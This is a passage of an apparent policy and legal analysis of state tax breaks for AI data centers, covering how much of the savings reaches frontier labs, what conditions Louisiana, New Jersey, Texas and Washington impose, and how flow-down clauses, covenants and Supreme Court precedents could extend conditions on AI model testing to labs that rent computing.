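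A change-in-tax clause lets one party adjust the price if a change in the law raises or lowers a specified tax during the contract. A clause that works in both directions would pass on savings and new costs, but a provider may try to negotiate one that only allows increases. The tax clause in Meta's agreement has no such adjustment for CoreWeave's own equipment costs.

Recent changes in state law have made these clauses more valuable. Virginia's tax on data center electricity is the first of its kind in the country, according to *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (TaxProf Blog, 2026). Washington State has ended its exemption for replacement servers, a change the governor's office expects to raise $60 million a year (Robinson, *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*, 2026). The governor now also wants to end the remaining exemption for new data centers. An operator that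 agreed to a five-year price before these changes could face a tax it had not included in that price.

The table shows who would probably gain or pay first under two common arrangements, assuming that neither contract has a change-in-tax clause.

| Change | Lab leases the building and buys the servers | Lab buys computing at a fixed price |
|---|---|---|
| Washington taxes replacement servers | The lab pays | The cloud provider pays until renewal |
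| Virginia taxes electricity | The lab pays if its lease passes on power costs | The cloud provider or its landlord pays |
| A county abates property tax on the building | The lab gains under a triple-net lease | The cloud provider or its landlord gains |

A lab that pays a fixed price therefore gets no benefit from new tax relief, but it is also protected from new taxes. As states withdraw tax breaks, labs with long cloud contracts may do better than those that buy their own servers.

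### An illustrative calculation for one chip

Suppose a neocloud in Texas spends $40,000 to buy and install one AI chip, including its share of the server and network equipment. The exemption from the state's 6.25% sales tax saves the company $2,500. If customers rent the chip for 80% of the hours in five years, or 35,040 hours, the saving is 7.1 cents per rented hour.

Rental prices depend on the chip, the length of the contract and the services included. The table uses an assumed price of $3 per hour and the three pass-through rates from the elasticity table.

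| Pass-through to the lab | Price cut per chip-hour | Share of a $3 price | Saving on 100,000 chips over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 1.2 cents | 0.4% | $42 million |
| 50% | 3.6 cents | 1.2% | $125 million |
| 83% | 5.9 cents | 2.0% | $208 million |

Even if the neocloud passed on the full tax saving, the assumed price would fall by only 2.4%. The cut would be 3.6% at a price of $2 per hour and 1.2% at $6. Because the neocloud saves the tax when it buys the chip but earns the rent over several years, the saving is worth about 9.4 cents per hour at a 10% cost of capital, instead of 7.1.

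Other channels appear smaller per chip. Abilene may be giving up about $128 million a year in city property tax on $47 billion of investment, if its abatement covers all the property. At that ratio, the tax saving on $40,000 of equipment is about $109 a year, or 1.6 cents per hour of use. The interest saving estimated for the Crane nuclear plant would be at most 0.2 cents per hour for a chip that draws one kilowatt, even if Microsoft received all of it and passed it on.

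Rental prices can easily move by more than the whole tax saving. CoreWeave said H100 prices stayed within 10% of their starting level, but 10% of a $3 price is 30 cents, more than four times the saving. Average prices alone therefore can't show whether an exemption reached customers.

These amounts also limit what a state can ask of a lab in return. At 50% pass-through, a lab renting 100,000 chips would gain about $25 million a year. If a condition on the exemption cost the lab more than that, through extra staff or a delayed model release, it would have a financial reason to rent elsewhere, though a shortage of capacity could still keep it at the site. The neocloud would lose its own $25 million a year if the state withdrew the exemption, so it has a reason to accept conditions even when the lab has none.

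### Evidence from data center construction

A tax break lowers the price of computing mainly by increasing supply, so its effect on prices depends on whether it attracts data centers, which state studies have examined. *Tax Expenditure Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025), written for the Minnesota legislature's budget office, used a statistical model to compare Minnesota with neighboring states that offer competing tax exemptions. It estimated that 50% of Minnesota's data center construction in 2013 would not have happened without the state's exemption, but only 24% in 2024.

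A 2019 study for Virginia's legislature attributed 90% of the state's data center construction to its exemption. Justice and Shepherd consider their lower figures better supported because they had nationwide data on active, planned and unfinished data centers. They also point out that an exemption loses its effect as other states adopt similar ones.

Both studies probably overstate the effect on the price a lab pays, because only an increase in the country's total computing capacity can lower the national price. A data center that chose Minnesota for its tax break might otherwise have gone to Iowa, in which case the tax break added nothing to that total.

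Virginia Senator Richard Stuart, a Republican, does not expect repeal of the exemptions to slow data center construction "one iota," according to Fortune (2026). If he is right about the whole country, the exemptions add little capacity and lower prices very little, so providers, landowners and chip suppliers keep most of the money. Industry executives say the tax treatment helps determine where companies build, but it could do that without changing how much they build in total.

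High pass-through is plausible over several years. The Tax Foundation warns that taxing purchases between businesses causes "tax pyramiding", in which a tax on equipment becomes part of the price of whatever that equipment produces. If a tax on servers raises cloud prices in this way, an exemption should lower them, because competing providers can build more capacity until prices fall toward costs. That depends on whether they can get enough chips and grid connections.

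Minnesota law requires an analysis of who benefits from the state's largest tax breaks, but Justice and Shepherd had no formal analysis of the data center exemption. They assumed that its benefits are distributed in the same way as the burden of business sales taxes in general. Nonresidents pay about a third of those taxes, and the highest-earning tenth of Minnesota households pays more than a fifth. This assumption divides the benefit among groups of people, so it cannot show how much Microsoft, a neocloud or a frontier lab gained.

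### The 7% estimate

Reports that repealing the exemptions could raise data center costs by about 7% come from an article by Ann Davis Vaughan in The Information. She wrote that repeal could add "7% or more" to equipment costs and several billion dollars to the price of each gigawatt of AI computing. *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* (Collins, 2026) reported this as a cost increase of "upwards of 7%", without limiting it to equipment in the headline. The original figure was a possible minimum for equipment, not a maximum for the whole data center.

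The figure is close to the sales tax rate, since exempt companies often avoid a tax of 6% or 7%. It measures the tax buyers would owe if suppliers did not lower their prices, rather than how much more a lab would pay.

A 7% tax on equipment adds less than 7% to the total cost of a data center. Equipment can account for up to 70% of that cost, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tax Laws Boost Return-on-Investment for Data Centers* (2026), a commentary by two tax advisers. At that share, the tax adds about 4.9% to the total. The share may be higher for AI data centers, and at 90% the tax would add 6.3%. The percentage effect on rent would be smaller still, because rent also covers electricity, staff, financing and profit.

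### Models of how AI suppliers respond

Two theoretical models show how AI companies might change their prices after a subsidy. In both, an AI developer sells to businesses that use its AI. A lab that gets its computing from a neocloud is the buyer, so these models are useful here mainly as a warning about sellers with market power.

In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) model a developer that expects a competitor to arrive later. The developer sets a fee and decides how much information and access to give a business that builds a product on its model. As the business learns to work with that model, switching becomes more expensive. The developer may therefore charge a low fee at first, so that the business uses the model heavily and stays.

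A subsidy for the business can end this strategy. Because the subsidy increases use, a high fee becomes more profitable for the developer. Xu and colleagues find that in some cases the developer makes the model less open and raises its fee by more than the subsidy, so the business pays more per use than it did without the subsidy. In other cases, a small subsidy benefits the two developers, the business and its consumers.

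The first outcome cannot occur under the competitive formula, because the buyer's share in that formula is never below zero. A neocloud with few rivals might respond similarly if it had been keeping prices low to attract a lab. But the mechanism depends on customers finding it harder to switch as they gain experience, and a lab can move between providers of the same Nvidia chips more easily than a business can rebuild its product around another model.

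Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, model one AI provider and two competing businesses that adapt its model with their own data. In their model, subsidies for the computing used in that adaptation help consumers only when computing and data preparation costs are relatively low. The subsidies can also raise the profits of both the provider and the businesses. A government that subsidizes AI use by hospitals or law firms could therefore increase a frontier lab's profits without subsidizing its data centers.

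The two models, the Minnesota study and The Information's estimate do not measure pass-through to a frontier lab. The percentages in the chip example are assumptions, and the real pass-through rate could be outside their range.

In a white paper on the Senate Finance Committee's website (2026), Senator Ron Wyden, the committee's senior Democrat, proposes a low single-digit percentage federal tax on data center operators' gross receipts. He predicts that the tax would fall mainly on "those causing the data center boom." That is likely for Google, which trains models in data centers it operates. A neocloud, however, would try to add the tax to its customers' bills. CoreWeave could argue that its agreement with Meta allows this, because the agreement exempts Meta only from taxes on CoreWeave's net income. Meta could reply that a tax on CoreWeave's receipts is not a tax on Meta's purchase.

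The 2026 repeals could help researchers measure pass-through by letting them compare similar contracts signed before and after a state ended its exemption, with states that kept theirs as a control group. The comparison would miss any price increase that happened everywhere at once. Researchers would also need the confidential order forms, which a state could require companies to submit when they apply for an exemption.

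## Conditions already attached to developers, neoclouds and utilities

Governments attach conditions to most of this support. Companies usually have to promise investment and jobs, and some also promise higher wages, lower water use or payments to local services. But the published terms in Louisiana, New Jersey, Texas and Washington State set no requirements for how a lab trains, tests or releases an AI model, and neither do the ten local agreements described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* (2026). The federation, a science policy group, had to obtain most of these agreements through public records requests.

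### What governments ask for

Investment and jobs are the most common conditions, but the promised jobs may not be at the data center. To qualify for New Jersey's AI tax credit, a company must invest $100 million and create 100 full-time jobs, according to *Next New Jersey Program*, from the New Jersey Economic Development Authority (NJEDA), which runs the program. The jobs must add to the company's workforce in the state, but they don't have to be at the subsidized building (NJEDA 2025). CoreWeave promised 143 jobs in return for the credit on its Kenilworth data center, and new office staff in Livingston, New Jersey, where it is based, could count toward that total.

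Even jobs at the site may do little for the local economy. Biz New Orleans' *2026 Study Questions Data Centers Job Impact* (2026) reports that four researchers who compared 254 Texas counties found little reliable evidence that data centers led to lasting job growth. But it also cites an estimate by the Brookings Institution, a think tank, that a county typically gains 100 to 200 jobs from its first large data center.

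Wage conditions can cover permanent staff, construction workers or both. New Jersey requires permanent jobs to pay at least 120% of the county's median salary, and NJEDA applies the state's prevailing wage rules to construction contracts. In Warrenton, Missouri, the new jobs must pay an average of at least $100,000 a year.

Energy and water terms vary more. In Lancaster, Pennsylvania, the developers may use at most 20,000 gallons of water a day, must get all their power from clean sources, and must report their energy use every year. In DeKalb, Illinois, clean energy is optional. In Festus, Missouri, the developers have no continuing duty to report energy or water use.

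Eight of the ten agreements include financial contributions. Lancaster's developers will give $20 million to a foundation and a clean energy fund, guaranteed by a letter of credit. Other payments are small compared with the tax relief in the same agreement. In Cedar Rapids, Iowa, the company will pay $18 million into a community fund over the life of the project and receive an estimated $529 million in tax rebates.

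Throughout its ten-year commitment, the company must also partner with a research university in New Jersey, a startup, or an organization that supports startups. It can do this by offering price concessions or AI support services. So the state is already willing to influence how a neocloud treats some of its customers, though only to give them cheaper or better access to AI. CoreWeave and NJEDA have created a $20 million fund for AI startups, according to Choose New Jersey's *NJEDA and CoreWeave Announce Creation of $20M AI Hub Fund*. The program encourages this kind of partnership, whether or not NJEDA counts the fund toward CoreWeave's credit.

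### Louisiana's framework of October 2026

In June 2026 Governor Jeff Landry ordered Louisiana Economic Development, the agency that runs the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, to write new conditions for the exemption. He and the agency announced the new requirements on October 29, according to WBRZ's *Landry announces new tax break requirements for data centers* (2026). Companies now need an invitation to take part and must submit a detailed attestation of how they will meet the state's criteria.

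The attestation covers the eight areas set out in Landry's order: protection of other electricity customers, grid reliability, jobs and training, local tax revenue, natural resources, community investment, support for local startups, and transparency (the Louisiana Office of the Governor's *Louisiana Ratepayer and Community Protection Initiative Criteria for LED Certifications* (2026)). The order mentions AI as a subject for training programs and as a technology that Louisiana can help power. Its transparency terms cover construction and the company's promises to the state, not AI systems.

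The agency may have the power to ask for more, because the Louisiana State Legislature's *RS 47:305.73* lets it include "any additional conditions that it deems appropriate" in its agreement with a data center. That wording seems broad enough for a condition on AI models, although a company could argue that such a condition has too little to do with a sales tax exemption. The agency would have the most influence at the invitation stage, before it has promised the company anything.

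The framework is weaker on enforcement. Applicants fill in a 17-page form with their own commitments, how they will measure them, and what they will do if they fall short. According to *Louisiana tightens data center tax break requirements* (Mckendry, 2026), the form sets no uniform financial penalties or schedule for progress reports. The agency will review submissions with the utility regulator, two environmental and energy departments and the project's proposed power supplier, but KPEL reports that it is unclear how they will decide whether a company has met the criteria.

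The Alliance for Affordable Energy, a consumer group, says the agency has no legal way to force a data center to comply. But the agency can end the exemption if a company breaks its obligations, and state and local authorities can then collect the tax. These are severe penalties for a broken promise to support a local school, so officials may hesitate to use them unless the whole project fails.

The promise to protect electricity customers also depends on a separate regulator, the Louisiana Public Service Commission. Landry's order requires data centers to pay the full cost of the new power plants and lines they need. But according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Louisiana’s New Policy Allows Even More Data Center Costs to be Passed*, the commission offers faster review to a utility whose data center customer covers at least half the cost of a new plant. A project could therefore qualify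 for the faster review and still fall short of Landry's order. The agency could then withhold the tax exemption but could not change the electricity rates.

The new conditions may not apply to some of the state's largest projects, which the agency certified before the framework existed. The agency did not say in its announcement whether those projects have to comply. The developer Applied Digital had also qualified for the exemption under the 2024 law, according to Trade & Industry Development. The agency would probably need each company's consent to add terms, unless the existing agreements already allow it to do so.

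### New Jersey's credit for CoreWeave

NJEDA's board approved CoreWeave's credit in November 2025 by 11 votes to none, according to the minutes published by NJEDA (2025). The program's formula, as NJEDA describes it, gives a company the smallest of three amounts. For CoreWeave's roughly $1.8 billion project, they are:

| Limit | Amount for CoreWeave |
|---|---|
| 0.1% of the investment for each new job | $257 million for 143 jobs |
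| 25% of the investment | $450 million |
| Fixed maximum | $250 million |

The fixed maximum applies, which works out to about $1.75 million per promised job. Because of that maximum, CoreWeave could create 139 jobs instead of the promised 143 and still qualify for the full amount if NJEDA recalculated the credit after a shortfall. At the program's minimum of 100 jobs, the formula would give it $180 million.

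CoreWeave will receive $50 million a year in tax credits for the first five years of a ten-year commitment to stay and keep the jobs, according to Inside Climate News' *Amid Affordability Crisis, New Jersey Hands $250 Million Tax Break*. Construction Owners' *NJ Gives $250M Data Center Tax Break to CoreWeave* (2026) reports that the state can reduce or revoke the credits if CoreWeave breaks that commitment. In the first five years, NJEDA can withhold the next credit. Once all the credits have been issued, it would have to recover money that CoreWeave has already used. CoreWeave may also transfer credits to another taxpayer, which could complicate recovery.

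Peter Chen of New Jersey Policy Perspective, a think tank, points out that the program does not require a community benefits agreement, whereas two earlier state programs required one for projects of $10 million or more. He also says that CoreWeave has to meet only minimum environmental standards. Although the program is specifically for AI companies and large AI data centers, its published terms cover jobs, money and partnerships and set no requirements for the AI systems that CoreWeave's customers will run.

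### Who checks, and when

Most programs begin with the company's own promises or reports. The table compares how governments check them.

| Support | Who attests or reports | Who checks, and when | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana exemption | The operator swears to its job and investment plans | The state agency, with no set reporting schedule | Loss of the exemption and collection of the tax |
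| New Jersey credit | The company applies with job and investment figures | NJEDA, over a ten-year commitment | Smaller credits or none |
| Texas exemption | The applicants commit to targets | The Comptroller; companies have five years to invest | Loss of registration, back taxes, penalties and interest |
| Washington exemption | Recipients report to the revenue department | The department; companies have six years to hire | The public cannot see whether anyone fell short |
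| Marysville, Ohio, abatement | The developer keeps financial records | A tax review council, with no set schedule | If the site closes for over a year, recovery of up to three years' tax |

Texas has strong penalties but checks compliance late and rarely. The Comptroller cannot declare a final shortfall until a company's five-year investment period ends, and had audited only about one in seven exempt sites by July 2026. A five-year wait may be reasonable for a construction target, since buildings take years to finish, but it would be far too long for a condition on AI development, because a lab could train and release several generations of models before the first check.

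In Washington State, the public cannot tell whether data centers created the jobs they promised. The legislature first required 35 permanent jobs at each data center. A month later it allowed companies to create three jobs per 20,000 square feet if that was fewer, so a 100,000-square-foot building needed 15. The building's owner and its tenants could each claim the exemption by counting the same jobs, according to an investigation by ProPublica and The Seattle Times.

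State law bars Washington's revenue department from publishing job numbers for each site. In its report for 2022, the department attributed 108,320 jobs to the 22 companies that used the exemption because it counted everyone they employed in the state, including all 70,379 of Microsoft's employees there. Microsoft told reporters that 417 people worked in its Washington data centers.

The department had reviewed hiring by 26 recipients, but would not name them or disclose whether any had fallen short. The governor and two legislative committee chairs are allowed to see the confidential figures. The governor's office had no record of asking for them, and three people who had chaired those committees since 2017 said they had not checked. The state's only public audit, in 2017, concluded that it was too early to judge. Illinois and Nevada publish job numbers for individual sites, so the figures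 do not have to be secret.

Governor Bob Ferguson's proposals would address some of this. Robinson reports that he would end the remaining exemption for new data centers and require operators to publish their water and energy use, meet strict water standards and pay for the power they use. If the legislature agrees, these duties would apply by law, so a company could not avoid them by declining a tax break. As Robinson describes them, the proposals do not cover job numbers or AI models.

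Some local agreements have more precise penalties. Warrenton's developer must make extra payments if it misses its job or wage targets, and El Paso, Texas, can reduce its tax rebates. The federation's summary is wrong that none of the ten agreements has binding job requirements. A city can enforce a modest payment more easily than it can cancel a whole deal. By contrast, Pima County, Arizona, can only meet with its developer and then try non-binding mediation if it believes the company has broken its renewable energy commitment.

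### Tenants, end users and AI models

Few of these instruments place duties on the company that uses the chips. The table includes the utility loans and tariffs from earlier sections.

| Instrument | Terms on tenants or end users | Terms on AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Louisiana exemption | The agreement lists every company that may use the exemption | None |
| New Jersey credit | The recipient must support a university, startup or similar partner | None |
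| Texas exemption | The application names the occupant but not its cloud customers | None |
| Washington exemption | Tenants can claim it | None |
| The federation's ten local agreements | Several cover leases or transfers; Warrenton's expects an end user to take over the lease or equipment | None |
| Federal utility loans | Customers may benefit but take on no duties | None |
| Large-load tariffs | The company that signs must pay minimum charges and provide collateral | None |

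Louisiana could use its list of recipients to obtain promises from some labs. A lab would have to be on the list to buy its own servers tax-free, and the agency could require a promise from the lab before adding it. A lab that only rented computing power from a neocloud would have no reason to be on the list.

The local agreements cover the sale of a site more fully than its lease. In Frederick County, Maryland, the developer needs the county's approval to transfer its obligations, which also bind later owners of the land. Cedar Rapids also requires consent for most transfers, but not for leases to third parties. In Festus, the developers may lease the site if they continue to meet their own obligations. A frontier lab is usually a tenant or cloud customer, so it could begin using the Cedar Rapids or Festus site without making any promise to the city.

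Some agreements could also make it harder to add a condition on AI later. In DeKalb, new local ordinances do not apply to the developers unless they agree. In Frederick County, the county breaches its agreement if it passes a law restricting the use of the site, so a later rule against training certain models there might expose the county to a claim for damages. The federation recommends that governments grant incentives only with a chance to reopen negotiations after five years.

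Advocates have not asked for conditions on AI models either, at least in the main guides to subsidies. The AI Now Institute's *Tax, Subsidies, and Incentives*, from a research group critical of the AI industry, recommends short abatements, good labor conditions, protection for school funding and annual disclosure of each subsidized company's name, tax savings, jobs and wages. It recommends no conditions on AI models. One likely reason is that local officials are responsible for taxes, land and water, and have little experience judging AI systems.

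### Nondisclosure agreements and unnamed users

Officials cannot negotiate with a lab if they do not know it is coming. Developers often ask them to sign nondisclosure agreements before discussing a project. In September 2026 Gabe Firment, a Louisiana legislator, signed one before a private meeting about a data center in Rapides Parish. He later said he "would not sign one again", according to *Gabe Firment backed tax breaks for unpopular data centers* (2026) in American Journal News, a partisan outlet.

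Secrecy weakens a condition in different ways depending on what officials know. If they do not know who will use the site, they can only write a condition that would apply to any future tenant, and the developer may refuse it for fear of driving customers away. If officials know the lab's name but cannot reveal it, residents and AI specialists cannot suggest suitable terms before the vote or check later whether the lab kept its promises.

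Confidentiality can continue after the vote. DeKalb treats building plans as confidential and gives the companies time to redact documents before it answers a public records request. In Texas, large electricity users must submit a sworn form to ERCOT, the state's grid operator, but ERCOT treats the customer information in it as protected (ERCOT, 2026).

A regulator may still learn who the user is. The title of Louisiana's case on the first three plants for Meta refers only to "a single customer", but the Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Referral of Interlocutory Ruling to Commissioners for Immediate Review* identifies the data center's owner as Laidley LLC, a Meta subsidiary. Entergy Louisiana offered the full version of its settlement only to commission staff and to parties that had signed confidentiality agreements, according to its *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant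 to Rule 57* (2025). Regulators could use a similar arrangement to review a lab's sensitive information without publishing it.

Ferguson wants to ban state and local agencies in Washington from signing nondisclosure agreements about data centers. The ban would let officials speak freely about what they know, but a landlord and a lab could still keep their own contract secret, as Hut 8 did when it described its Texas tenant only as an "investment-grade customer". A government that wants the tenant's name would have to require it in the application.

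### Indiana's bargaining power

Local officials can demand more when developers have few other places to build. In Indiana, 36 of 92 counties have moratoriums or bans on data centers, according to Indiana Public Media's *Several Indiana cities sour on local tax breaks for data centers*. Justin Ross, an economist at Indiana University, says officials are realizing that they can refuse a tax break, ask developers for more and get it.

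In 2026, Kokomo told the developer Digital Realty that its planned 476-acre campus would receive no local tax abatement, and the company accepted. Mayor Tyler Moore said the city had "rolled the dice". Kokomo expects $44 million to $55 million a year in property tax once the campus is complete in 2033.

Other Indiana cities have had mixed results. In La Porte, Microsoft gave up an agreement to pay $100 million over 40 years instead of property tax, and will now pay the tax in full. Microsoft had already said it would stop seeking local tax breaks, so the city's bargaining power may not have been the cause. In Indianapolis, a council committee recommended rejecting about $113 million in tax breaks for the developer DC Blox, two months after another city body approved $240 million for Sabey Data Centers.

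St. Joseph County approved a large abatement for Amazon in 2024, after economic development officials warned that the company would otherwise leave. Council member Randy Figg now regrets his vote and doubts that warning. He and three colleagues asked Amazon to reconsider the terms, but the county had already signed a contract and the company declined. Figg said he did not blame Amazon for keeping to the contract.

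The Indiana officials used their bargaining power to get more tax revenue, and none of them is reported to have asked who would use the chips or for what. Kokomo, for example, could have asked Digital Realty to disclose its major tenants. But a city that grants no tax abatement can't take one back if the developer breaks such a promise, so it would need to put the condition and a penalty in a zoning approval or a separate development agreement.

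## How the law carries a condition from a recipient to its customer

A contract normally binds only the parties that sign it, a rule lawyers call privity of contract. If Kokomo had persuaded Digital Realty to promise that nobody would train an untested AI model on its campus, the city could have sued Digital Realty for breaking the promise. It could not have sued a tenant that trained one, because the tenant had promised the city nothing. A lab renting computing power from that tenant would have had no contract with the city or even the landlord.

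Governments can get around this rule by making the recipient copy the duty into its own contracts, by attaching the duty to the land, or by passing a statute that also covers companies that did not sign.

### Flow-down clauses and covenants

A flow-down clause is a term that a recipient must copy into its contracts with tenants, customers or subcontractors. The clause binds the customer because the customer signed the contract.

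Every contract in the chain has to include the condition. At Abilene, Crusoe's project company would have to put the city's condition in Oracle's lease, and Oracle would have to repeat it in its cloud contract with OpenAI. If Oracle left it out, the city could penalize the project company, which could pursue Oracle, but neither would have a claim against OpenAI. The city could gain the right to enforce the condition directly by requiring each contract to name it as a third-party beneficiary, someone who can enforce a contract without having signed it. American courts are reluctant to infer that right, so the contracts have to state it.

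A covenant that runs with the land is a promise that binds later owners or tenants of a property. Under the traditional test, the original parties must have intended it to bind their successors, the later party must have had notice of it, and the promise must "touch and concern" the land. A limit on a site's water use would meet these requirements, but a duty to test a model before release would probably not, because the model can run anywhere. A ban on using the building for training runs above a certain size, unless the user has filed a safety report, would have a better chance. Some courts have relaxed the traditional test, but a county could not rely on a court doing so.

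A covenant also binds only companies with an interest in the property. At Abilene it could bind Oracle, which leases the buildings, but not OpenAI, which buys a service. In Effingham County it could bind OpenAI if the company leases or owns property there.

### What airports must put in their leases

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already uses both tools. Under the FAA's *Airport Sponsor Assurances* (2025), an airport that accepts an FAA grant agrees to "insert and enforce" certain terms in its leases and contracts with companies that provide aviation services to the public. The terms require an airline to serve all users on a reasonable basis, without unjust discrimination, and to charge reasonable prices. An airline that has never received a federal grant still owes these duties because they are in its lease.

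The FAA's *Contract Provision Guidelines for Obligated Sponsors and Airport Improvement Program Projects* (2025) contains the civil rights clauses, and airports must copy the mandatory text without changes. The clauses ban discrimination on grounds such as race, sex, age and disability, and they apply to shops and restaurants in the terminal even though federal grants never pay for them. If the airport bought or improved the leased land with a grant, the lease must also include a nondiscrimination clause as a covenant running with the land.

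The same clauses require a contractor to open its records to the airport and the FAA, and to repeat the terms in its subcontracts. If the contractor breaks the terms, the airport must impose the penalties that it or the FAA considers appropriate, which can include withholding payment or canceling the contract. Many of the airport's own promises last for the useful life of what the grant paid for, up to 20 years. Promises attached to land bought with federal money have no time limit.

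A state could copy this design by exempting a neocloud's servers from sales tax only if the neocloud put a fixed text in its contract with every customer that trains very large models. The text could require the customer to test each model and give the state its records, and allow the neocloud to suspend service if the customer refused.

Labs could avoid such a clause more easily than airlines can. An airline that wants to serve Atlanta has to use an airport there, and the FAA's terms also apply at other airports that have taken grants. A lab can train its model in another state, so a county that imposed the clause alone might only drive customers away. The clause would be much harder to avoid in a federal program or in the exemptions of several large states.

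### When a customer counts as a recipient

A government can instead pass a statute that applies to every company receiving its aid, whatever the contracts contain. Courts then have to decide which companies receive the aid and which only benefit from it. The US Supreme Court made that distinction in three cases about federal laws against discrimination.

**Grove City College v. Bell (1984).** Grove City, a private college in Pennsylvania, refused all direct government aid, but many of its students paid for their education with federal grants. The Department of Education asked the college to promise to obey Title IX, the law against sex discrimination in federally aided education. When the college refused, the Department moved to end the students' grants.

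The Court ruled against the college. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the text of Title IX contains "no hint" that aid paid through students differs from aid paid directly to a school. Students had to use the grants for education, and Congress had meant the money to support colleges. The Court applied Title IX only to the college's financial aid program, but Congress extended it to the whole institution in 1988.

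The case would help a government bind a lab if the support were earmarked for that lab. Suppose a state paid a neocloud $100 million that it could use only to provide computing power to Anthropic. The state would have a strong argument that Anthropic was the intended recipient, even though the neocloud received the money. An ordinary tax exemption for a neocloud isn't earmarked for any customer. If the state instead gave Anthropic a voucher to spend at any neocloud, the neocloud that accepted it would be in the same position as the college.

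In *Department of Transportation v. Paralyzed Veterans of America* (1986), disability groups argued that airlines had to obey Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which bans disability discrimination in federally aided programs, because the government paid for airport runways. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument 6–3. The grants went to airport operators, and "not a single penny" went to the airlines.

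The majority reasoned that a recipient accepts the duty in return for the money and can avoid it by declining the money. Only the airports had that choice. The groups replied that the airports had passed the aid to the airlines in the form of runways built with the money. The Court answered that this confused recipients with beneficiaries, and that a law covering everyone who benefited would have almost no limit. Trucking companies, for example, would become part of a federal program because they use federally funded highways.

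A lab that rents from a subsidized neocloud is in the same position as the airline. CoreWeave can accept or refuse a tax exemption and its conditions. OpenAI makes no such choice when it buys computing power from CoreWeave, even if CoreWeave charges it a lower price.

The federal utility loans are a harder case, because Georgia Power must pass their financial benefit on to customers or communities, and OpenAI is a customer in Effingham County. A court would still probably treat OpenAI as a beneficiary rather than an intended recipient. Otherwise, every household on Georgia Power's network would be a recipient too, which is the kind of unlimited coverage the Court rejected.

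In a footnote, the Court also accepted that aid need not be money, and said the recipient is whoever gets the "thing of value" that the grant statute provides. A law that gave labs free use of government computers would therefore make them recipients.

The Court also held that air traffic control was not financial assistance to airlines, because the government owned and operated the system. It called this a program with "many beneficiaries but no recipients". The same reasoning could apply to the gas plant that the government is expected to own in Pike County, if the government also operates it. OpenAI would then not become a recipient of federal aid just by using the plant's electricity.

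Renee Smith, a volleyball player, sued the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) under Title IX after it refused to let her compete as a graduate student. She argued that Title IX covered the NCAA because it received dues from colleges that received federal money. In *National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Smith* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the dues did not make the NCAA a recipient of federal funds. Smith had not claimed that the colleges paid the dues with federal funds earmarked for that purpose.

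A discount from a subsidized neocloud would probably have the same result. CoreWeave could use part of its New Jersey tax credit to lower the price it charges OpenAI, which would remain a beneficiary unless the state had reserved the money for it.

Smith also argued that an organization should be covered if a recipient gives it control of a funded program, and the Court left that question to the lower courts. Later in 1999, a federal appeals court rejected a similar argument in Cureton v. NCAA because colleges kept the power to make their own decisions, including whether to leave the association. A government might still make the argument against a lab that controlled a subsidized site. OpenAI, for example, controls the design of SB Energy's Milam County campus, although controlling the cooling and chip layout is less than controlling the whole operation.

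The table applies the three decisions to different ways of supporting a lab's computing.

| Arrangement | Closest precedent | Probable status of the lab |
|---|---|---|
| The lab claims a tax exemption and buys its own servers | The footnote on nonmoney aid in Paralyzed Veterans | Recipient, if the law treats an exemption as aid |
| The lab rents from a neocloud that has an exemption | Paralyzed Veterans | Beneficiary |
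| A neocloud receives money reserved for the lab's computing | Grove City | Recipient |
| A neocloud shares part of its subsidy through a lower price | Smith | Beneficiary |
| The lab controls a subsidized site that another company owns | The question left open in Smith | Uncertain |
| The lab uses power from a plant that the government owns and operates | Air traffic control in Paralyzed Veterans | Beneficiary |

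The first row has a condition because courts do not always treat tax relief as financial assistance. In Buettner-Hartsoe v. Baltimore Lutheran High School Association (2024), a federal appeals court held that a private school's exemption from income tax did not make the school subject to Title IX. Title IX also excludes "a contract of insurance or guaranty" from the kinds of aid through which agencies enforce it. A new law that copied this wording might not cover Southern's loans, which the Federal Financing Bank makes and the Department of Energy guarantees.

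These cases interpret statutes that Congress wrote, so a legislature can write a broader one. Texas could define a recipient of its exemption to include any company that uses exempt servers to train a model. But a lab that never applied for the exemption might then argue that the state was regulating it rather than setting a condition on a subsidy, which would raise the preemption questions discussed below.

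### How Congress answered the airline decision

Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting in Paralyzed Veterans, pointed to a way of applying the disability rules to airlines without calling them recipients. Because an airline needs a lease to use an airport, the Department of Transportation could require every federally aided airport to obtain a promise from its airlines to follow the rules. The department's deputy secretary had told Congress in 1984 that it had this power. The majority neither approved nor rejected the idea.

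Congress then regulated the airlines directly. In October 1986, just over three months after the decision, President Reagan signed the Air Carrier Access Act. DREDF's *U.S. Department of Transportation v. Paralyzed Veterans of America* says the act applies to all commercial airlines, whether or not they receive federal money. DREDF is a disability rights group that filed a brief in the case and then campaigned for the act.

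The act covers flights from airports that take no federal grants, and it could take effect before old leases expired. Airlines cannot avoid it by moving to another airport. Their duties under the act cover the conduct of their employees and contractors, according to International Airport Review's *PVA responds to 'Airline Passengers with Disabilities Bill of Rights'* (2022).

Direct regulation also lets the government change the rules without renegotiating leases. In December 2024 the department issued new standards for helping passengers who use wheelchairs, including staff training and compensation for damaged wheelchairs. Major airlines challenged the rule in court, as Democracy Forward's *Defending Safety and Dignity for Air Travelers With Disabilities* reports.

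Even before the act, the airlines had to obey a general ban on disability discrimination. The Civil Aeronautics Board, then their economic regulator, had based the ban on its power to require safe and adequate service. The airlines' victory in court freed those without subsidies only from the more detailed service and compliance rules. An AI regulator with similar powers could impose a basic duty on all labs, and subsidy conditions could add stricter terms.

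### Limits on what a government can demand

An agency can impose only the conditions its statute allows. Louisiana's development agency has unusually broad power to add terms to its data center agreements. An agency without such power would probably need the legislature to authorize a condition on AI models. The condition must also be clear enough for a company to know what it is accepting. In Grove City, the Supreme Court wrote that Congress may attach "reasonable and unambiguous conditions" to aid that colleges are free to refuse.

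The Court has also required federal grant conditions to relate to the purpose of the grant. In South Dakota v. Dole (1987), it let Congress withhold highway money from states with a drinking age below 21, because the condition served safe travel. The rule developed in cases about grants to states, so it is less certain whether it applies to a loan to a private company.

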